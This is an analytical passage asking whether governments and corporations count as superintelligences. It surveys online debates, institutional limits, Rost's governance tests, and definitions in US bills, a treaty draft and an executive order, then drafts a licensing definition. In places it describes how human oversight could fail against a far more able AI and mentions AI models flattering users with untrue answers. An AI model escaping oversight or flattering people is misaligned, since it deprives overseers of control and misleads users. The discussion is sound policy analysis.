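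Chiang and Stross make nearly the same comparison, but Chiang uses it to play down the danger from AI and Stross uses it to argue that our defences are weak. Others find the comparison reassuring, because companies have made the world much richer without destroying it. The right conclusion depends on what goals the machines would have, how much more able than companies they would be, and who could stop them, none of which is settled by calling something a superintelligence.

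Alexander accepts that companies and future AIs are both non-human optimizers, but denies that one danger is evidence against another. He parodies that reasoning with a writer who notices that many film stars campaign on climate change, points to sexual harassment in Hollywood, and concludes that harassment is the real problem, not global warming. Alexander adds that the worry about AI began with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up, so the psychology of technology billionaires can't explain it.

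Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. One suggested worrying about both AI and capitalism. Another argued that companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a powerful AI, so their motives are part of the risk from AI. That argument is stronger than Chiang's because it relies on cause and effect instead of resemblance. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) sorts the problems one by one, classing AI models' tendency to flatter their users as a technological problem and the question of who pays for their electricity as a problem of incentives. This is more useful than naming one "real" danger, though the categories overlap, since developers also have an incentive to build models that flatter people.

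Alexander promised to answer Chiang if Chiang ever made a direct argument about AI, and Chiang later made one. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang examined the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion and argued that they make it look less and less plausible. Whether or not Chiang is right, this is a better kind of argument because it concerns what machines could do.

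Phil Goetz used an even more alarming label in the LessWrong post *The UFAI among us*, where "UFAI" means "unfriendly AI", one whose goals conflict with ours. Yet Goetz argues that companies have developed values much like human ones, including loyalty, status, independence and power. Goetz infers that competition produces such values in any sufficiently intelligent agent. Goetz doesn't think employees simply pass on their own goals, because then Apple would try to make money for its employees rather than for itself.

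The evidence for this is weak. One commenter replied that Apple makes money for its shareholders, who are people. Another pointed out that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a paperclip-maker would seek them too. A third noted that companies don't seem to get bored or feel compassion for one another. Goetz admitted choosing the term "UFAI" "more for emotional impact than out of belief in its accuracy".

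In the same discussion, Yudkowsky found it amusing that people who call companies superintelligences rarely say the same of governments and religions. He suspected they chose the label to suit their politics, and complained that the label drew effort away from a neglected danger towards a cause that already had millions of supporters. Some replied that the biggest companies affect their lives more than many governments do. But anyone who applies the label consistently must also include charities, and one commenter asked whether the Singularity Institute, legally a nonprofit corporation, was an unfriendly AI too.

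On Arbital, Yudkowsky criticizes such arguments for the "noncentral fallacy", which means putting something in a category it barely fits and then assuming it has the features of typical members. He also objects to inferring that superintelligences must be harmless because companies are a precedent for them. And he calls it "derailing" to say that companies are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

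### What holds institutions back

The first commenter's point about human values is more useful as an argument about safety. Yudkowsky notes that even tobacco companies consist of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their managers, staff and owners at once, though a board could conceivably talk itself into a decision that destroyed everyone, including the directors. There are also limits to what employees will do to keep their company in business, and to what most officials will do to preserve their ministry.

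This protects insiders much better than outsiders. A commenter on Goetz's post mentions the Aztecs, who fought wars to capture people and sacrificed many of them, though historians disagree about how many. The Aztec state was made up of humans, but their values did not save the captives. A government's own members may also fail to restrain it if its procedures produce a policy that none of them wants, as happened to Pettit's worker-owners.

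Yudkowsky also points out that companies operate among rivals of equal ability, governments, customers and larger alliances. The law can also punish managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who risked prison would get only part of the benefit. States have rivals too, though imprisoning a head of state is much harder. An AI far ahead of everyone else might face no rivals of equal ability, and its copies might cooperate perfectly instead of looking after themselves.

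Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, concludes that companies are "kind of" superintelligent. He compares them to a disk sent by post, which delivers an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. Miles thinks governments can control companies in large part because companies react slowly.

He also simulated teams in which each person has one idea and the team uses the best. The best idea from a hundred people was only about 25% better than a typical individual's, and the best from a thousand was about 35% better. (With the spread of quality he describes, the gains should be nearer 50% and 65%, but they level off in the same way.) Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the team recognises its best idea. In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to human experts but helped it win the game. Miles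 expects that a company playing Go would have rejected the move.

These limits matter for safety because regulators are human too, so they can usually understand a company's plan and often have time to respond. Intelligence therefore affects danger even if it is independent of goals, as the orthogonality thesis holds. An agent with bad goals can do more harm if it is cleverer, and can be harder to stop if it is faster.

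### Whether institutions are good practice for machines

The comparison might also help people make AI safer. Commenting on Benthall's post, Ilya Shpitser suggested starting with the easier problem of making existing organisations such as Microsoft, the United Nations or North Korea serve people better. Benthall strongly agreed. Shpitser argued that we have more time with organisations because they won't suddenly become far more capable, that we can experiment on them, and that we can still understand their goals and methods. Shpitser thought that if we can't manage even this, we have no hope with an AI that rapidly improves itself.

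Muehlhauser replied that we couldn't make a company friendly as a test, because working out what friendliness requires probably takes a superintelligence. Another participant thought organisations might be the harder problem, since people lie, forget and embezzle, whereas a computer's processor gets accurate data from its memory. This second argument looks weaker now because, although computer hardware is still reliable, today's AI models often give people the answers they want to hear even when those answers are untrue.

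Shpitser was right that organisations are easier to study, but wrong to conclude that failure with them would leave no hope for AI, because engineers can retrain a model and test it thousands of times, which is impossible with a diplomat. Some lessons from organisations should apply to AI, such as the value of outside audits, divided powers and rewards that are hard to cheat, but methods that rely on shame, fear of prison or an employee's conscience may not work on a machine.

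Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, identifies a deeper obstacle. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow their rulers' reasons and judge their performance. Rost derived six tests from these theories and tried each on an existing institution. He then applied them to an imaginary superintelligence that has limited legal powers and is at least trying to do its job.

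| Test | Existing institution | What happens there | Problem with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people accept its reasons? | A secret algorithm that advises judges on sentencing in Wisconsin | Judges get warnings about it and make the final decision | People may be unable to follow its reasons even with full access to them |
| Can anyone hold it to account? | Central banks | Legislators can check inflation, question the bank and replace its leaders | Overseers can't judge its work or its explanations |
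| Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | They had six-month terms and faced strong social pressure to step down | It must accept limits that it could escape |
| Can people contest its power? | The European Commission | Courts, parliaments and member states can check it, though critics want more | Its power comes from its ability, which no reform removes |
| Does it keep to its own tasks? | The European Union's "yellow card" | National parliaments can force a review of a proposal but can't block it | People keep giving it more tasks because it does them better |
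| Can the system survive its failure? | Financial regulation since the 2008 crisis | Governments added safeguards, but fewer than critics wanted | Too much depends on a single agent |

Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems and technical progress might solve the problems of accountability and correction. He thinks we need new political theory for the other two.

He also warns that separate checks could start to fail together. Suppose a central bank faces three independent checks that each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the overseers' ability to understand what is going on, and that ability fails 20% of the time, the abuse can get past all of them 20% of the time.

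One objection to Rost's tests is that they come from democratic theory, so a ruler whom nobody can understand is bound to fail them. He answers that the tests aren't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results. This only partly meets the objection. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so we should expect checks to fail across such a gap. His work is more useful for describing how checks would fail than for showing that any particular machine would make them fail. It also suggests that people could lose control of a very able ruler with good intentions, so it isn't enough to ask about a candidate's intentions.

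Legislators can question a central banker and understand the answers. The Wisconsin algorithm was hard to check because its developer kept it secret, not because it was beyond human understanding. If a government replaced most of its officials with far more capable AI agents, people could lose the ability to understand its decisions, and the government could lose the officials who might refuse a monstrous order.

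A judge should therefore decide whether a candidate is superintelligent by looking only at its ability, and consider its goals, its resources and the people who could stop it separately. The government whose secret project produced a self-replicating assembler may be the most dangerous institution on Earth, but it is not a superintelligence. Even if we count all its scientists, it has shown outstanding ability in only one field.

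## Writing a definition and testing it on hard cases

Several campaigners, legislators and treaty drafters have written definitions of superintelligence, mostly to stop anyone from building it. They disagree widely about how much ability to require.

### The wording now in use

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the statement, and almost 65,000 people signed it. The statement doesn't define superintelligence, but an accompanying note describes something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's strictest wording, except that "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together.

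A bill before the US Senate requires much less. In the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal define artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
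- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It might be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The vague wording does little harm in this bill because no penalty depends on it. Developers of "advanced" AI systems must submit to government testing, and face a fine of at least $1 million a day if they refuse. The bill defines "advanced" systems as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

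Much more depends on the wording of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in the Congress of the time. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning any AI system that can "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's leading AI models can arguably do that, so the ban might have covered products already on sale. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the wording. Their press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and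 capabilities across most domains". An AI would now have to exceed humans, not just match them, and do so in most domains rather than "a broad range". But neither document specifies which humans, and exceeding a typical person in most domains is far easier than exceeding the best.

Both summaries also cover any AI that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an earlier release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers more broadly to systems with "the capacity to overthrow human governments". Using the overthrow of governments as the test of a dangerous ability measures power at least as much as intelligence, since ordinary armies have overthrown many governments. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also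 ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, which a program that bluffs at poker has.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper first describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The treaty itself defines it as any AI whose thinking is so superhuman that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. An AI that was brilliant at virology and persuasion but hopeless at composing music might meet the second definition but not the first.

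Nobody could safely run a conclusive test of whether an AI meets the treaty's definition of superintelligence, so inspectors would instead measure the computation used to train it. The draft bans training an AI with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the amount at which the duties in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill begin. It also treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, because it could cover spellcheckers, which it should not. But they worry that a definition limited to today's methods would encourage researchers to invent methods it did not cover.

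President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to whatever existing law counts as AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that this covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". The definition requires no particular level of ability, so a spam filter counts as a Super Intelligence. Read literally, it might exclude a machine that chose its own objectives, although that is the kind of machine people worry about most.

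The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress could adopt it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence, except when referring to a model that has reached or nearly reached "the high bar of super intelligence". Anyone writing a US rule about superintelligence now has to define the word in the rule, or readers may think the word includes spam filters.

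AI companies' descriptions, such as OpenAI's comparison with experts and large corporations, are less formal. Giella quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The multiplier means little without a scale. For example, reaching an outcome a thousand times rarer adds only about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power.

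### Whether they exclude governments by ability

Nearly all of these definitions apply only to AI, so a government cannot meet them, however intelligent it is. If we delete the reference to AI and apply the definitions again, we can find out whether they would also exclude a government for lack of ability.

| Definition | Would a government then qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | It is slow, and no better than its best member at work that people can't divide |
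| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Nearly | It pursues broad aims for decades, employs experts in most fields and can rewrite its own constitution, but the risks it poses have precedents |
| Sanders and Casar's wording of 23 September | Yes, if "human" means a typical person | Its staff include people who are better than a typical person in almost every domain |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No | A nuclear-armed state might be able to destroy humanity, but because of its warheads and not because of superhuman thinking |
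| The executive order | Yes | It makes predictions, recommendations and decisions every day |
| OpenAI's description | No | It does enough work, but it employs experts and does not exceed them in most domains |

The two bills and the executive order therefore exclude governments mainly or entirely because of their origin. This is reasonable in a law, since a court can tell a ministry from a computer program much more easily than it can measure intelligence. But these definitions are not evidence that governments lack superintelligence.

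A system's origin will also be harder to judge as officials and AI agents start to share work. A ban on certain AI systems could cover a ministry's software but not the ministry that directs it, even if the two were dangerous only together.

### The "country of geniuses"

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is artificial by any standard, so any dispute over whether it is a superintelligence has to be about ability. In early 2026 a LessWrong author wrote that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence. Amodei had said in an interview that intelligence has diminishing returns. He thought there was a lot of room to improve in chess or Go, but in biology you eventually have to run experiments and get medicines through the regulatory system, so he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. The LessWrong author thought that a real superintelligence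 would get around such bottlenecks and might, for instance, develop advanced nanotechnology in far less than a couple of decades.

One commenter replied that the datacentre fits the author's definition. According to the post, believing in superintelligence roughly means believing that intelligence above the human level brings large gains in the ability to steer the world, and that it is practical to build a system that has it. The commenter thought that Amodei clearly believes in superintelligence and just expects it to solve problems more slowly. The author admitted that the wording allowed this reading, but answered that the rest of the post made clear they did not mean the datacentre.

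Another commenter looked up how other people define "superintelligence", from Bostrom to Wiktionary, and found variations on "something much smarter than we are". Many of those people expect a superintelligence to transform the world, but they don't make that part of the definition. This seems right. Whether clinical trials would slow down a superintelligence depends on clinical trials as well as on intelligence, and we couldn't ask the question if the definition already included the answer. The author offered to use a different term for the belief that vastly greater intelligence quickly overcomes apparent limits, if somebody could suggest one.

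A datacentre running a million fast copies of a brilliant AI raises the same question as a government, because both are collectives. People who exclude governments because a crowd of human-level minds is still only human-level would have to exclude the copies for the same reason. Those who include the copies because of what they can do together need some other reason to exclude governments.

Speed is a good candidate for what separates a superintelligence from a human organisation. Suppose that 10,000 AI agents are each as able as a leading human expert and work 50 times as fast. Together they do the work of 500,000 people, slightly more than the 400,000 who worked on Apollo. But if a tenth of a project's thinking must be done in sequence, Amdahl's law keeps a human organisation below 10 times the speed of one person, however many people it recruits. The agents could reach nearly 500 times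 the speed of one person.

A drafter can settle the dispute about the datacentre by deciding whether to limit how long the humans have. If the candidate must do far better than humans in the same amount of time, the country of geniuses in the datacentre probably qualifies. If it must do things humans could not do however long they took, the country of geniuses may not qualify, because enough human geniuses might do the same work over enough centuries. The first rule admits what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, the second admits only quality superintelligence, and neither admits governments. The LessWrong author seems to want something like the second rule.

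### Weyl's social definition

Weyl would include both governments and machines. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported in 2025, he argued that we should think of artificial superintelligence as another way to map, and so extend, human relationships, rather than as something unique. He compared superintelligence to the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that living things and their environment form one system that regulates itself. Weyl thinks that when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He thinks they also become less useful because they don't fit into the way people work.

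Weyl strongly emphasized common knowledge, which is what everybody knows that everybody else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it together only after a child laughs in public. Weyl thinks that censorship in China and divisive social media in the West both damage common knowledge. He praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people which opinion groups a post belongs to and what apparently opposed groups have in common.

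This is a useful way to think about what to build. A government that knows what its citizens agree on can do things that a better-informed government of a divided country can't. Anyone who judges an institution only by how clever its staff are would miss that.

Weyl's definition is a poor way to sort cases, though. Corporations and religions can do things that no individual can, but so can two people carrying a piano upstairs. Weyl also said that whether an intelligent system monitors itself and responds to new information by its own internal logic matters more than whether it completes tasks as a human would, but many simple machines monitor themselves. A law that restricted superintelligence in this sense would restrict churches, so people who agree with Weyl about how to design AI still need another definition for regulating it.

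### Drafting in order

Weyl wants to influence engineers and Sanders wants to ban a product, so they need different definitions. A drafter should therefore decide on the purpose first and make the other choices to suit it. Suppose that a legislature wants to license any system so capable that existing institutions could not keep up with it. The drafter could make the choices as follows.

1. **Purpose.** The definition should cover systems that could out-think the organisations responsible for checking them.
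2. **Carrier.** This is the kind of thing that can qualify. The drafter starts with "a single mind", because that is what most people picture.
3. **Comparator.** Organisations will do the checking, so the candidate has to beat the best existing human organisation at each kind of work. The candidate itself does not count as one of those organisations.
4. **Breadth.** The candidate has to win at practically every kind of intellectual work, including work that people can't divide among themselves.
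5. **Speed and resources.** Both sides get the same amount of time, because a regulator who understands a plan a year too late can't stop it. The drafter sets no limit on resources, since an expensive system can be as dangerous as a cheap one. A psychologist who wanted to know how well groups think would need to make resources equal.
6. **Exclusions.** The drafter adds none until the rest of the definition has been tried on real cases. If the first line exempted governments, nobody would notice that the other lines covered the post office.

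The first draft then reads:

> A superintelligence is a single mind that far outperforms the best existing human organisation at practically every kind of intellectual work, when both have the same amount of time.

"Far" and "practically every" still need numbers. A regulator might choose 200 kinds of task in advance and require the candidate to win at least nine contests out of ten on at least 190 of them. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but everyone would know them before the contests began.

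In the table below, the 10,000 agents are the fast, expert-level ones from the comparison with Apollo. The last case is a single AI that works quickly and beats every human group at practically everything.

| Case | First draft | After revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | No | No | It is slow, rivals match it at most things, and it is no better than its best member at work that people can't divide |
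| The best human team | No | No | It leads in only a few fields |
| The scientific community | No | No | Nobody directs it as a whole, and it takes months or years to settle a question |
| Natural selection | No | No | It can't attempt most of the tasks |
| A chess program | No | No | It is superb in only one field |
| 10,000 AI agents | No | Probably yes | They are not a single mind, but they may outperform any human organisation in the same time |
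| One AI that beats every human group | Yes | Yes | It meets every condition |

### One revision and what it costs

The first draft wrongly excludes the 10,000 agents. The legislature wanted to license systems that institutions can't keep up with, and the agents may well be such a system. A company could avoid the licence by running many copies of a good model instead of building one better model. Lawyers could also use the phrase "a single mind" to repeat the philosophers' argument about group agents, and the company would insist that its agents are only individuals who happen to cooperate.

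The drafter can fix this by changing the carrier:

> A superintelligence is **any system whose parts work under common direction** and that far outperforms the best existing human organisation at practically every kind of intellectual work, given the same amount of time.

The verdict on the agents is only "probably yes" because it depends on their performance, not their number, so the regulator would have to test them. At ordinary human speed, they would be 10,000 experts, fewer people than NASA employs, and would probably not meet the definition. Even the fast agents could fall short if they shared the same blind spots and approved one another's mistakes.

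The new wording removes the simplest reason for excluding governments. A government is now excluded only if it lacks the required ability, and its ability can change. If a ministry delegated nearly all its thinking to fast AI agents, the ministry as a whole might qualify as a superintelligence, and the state would have to license itself. That is awkward, but it follows from the law's purpose, because such a ministry could be as hard to check as a company that owned the same agents.

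The definition could exempt organisations in which humans do all the thinking. This would reassure existing ministries without exempting anything that meets the definition today. Exempting every government would be a mistake, because the exemption would also cover a state that ran the 10,000 agents itself.

"Common direction" also creates a loophole. A company could avoid the definition by letting its agents trade with one another in a market that nobody directs, or by spreading them across several firms. The drafter could delete the phrase, but the regulator would then have to consider whole markets and the scientific community, which it could not license because no one could apply on their behalf.

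Testing is the largest practical problem. Contests against the best human organisations at 200 kinds of task would be slow and expensive, and they could begin only after somebody had built the system. A regulator would want an earlier test, such as the training limits in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and MIRI's treaty. But those limits apply to the computing used to train a model, and 10,000 copies take no more training than one. To detect the copies, the regulator would also have to monitor the computers running them. Scher and colleagues would require monitored facilities for any group of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
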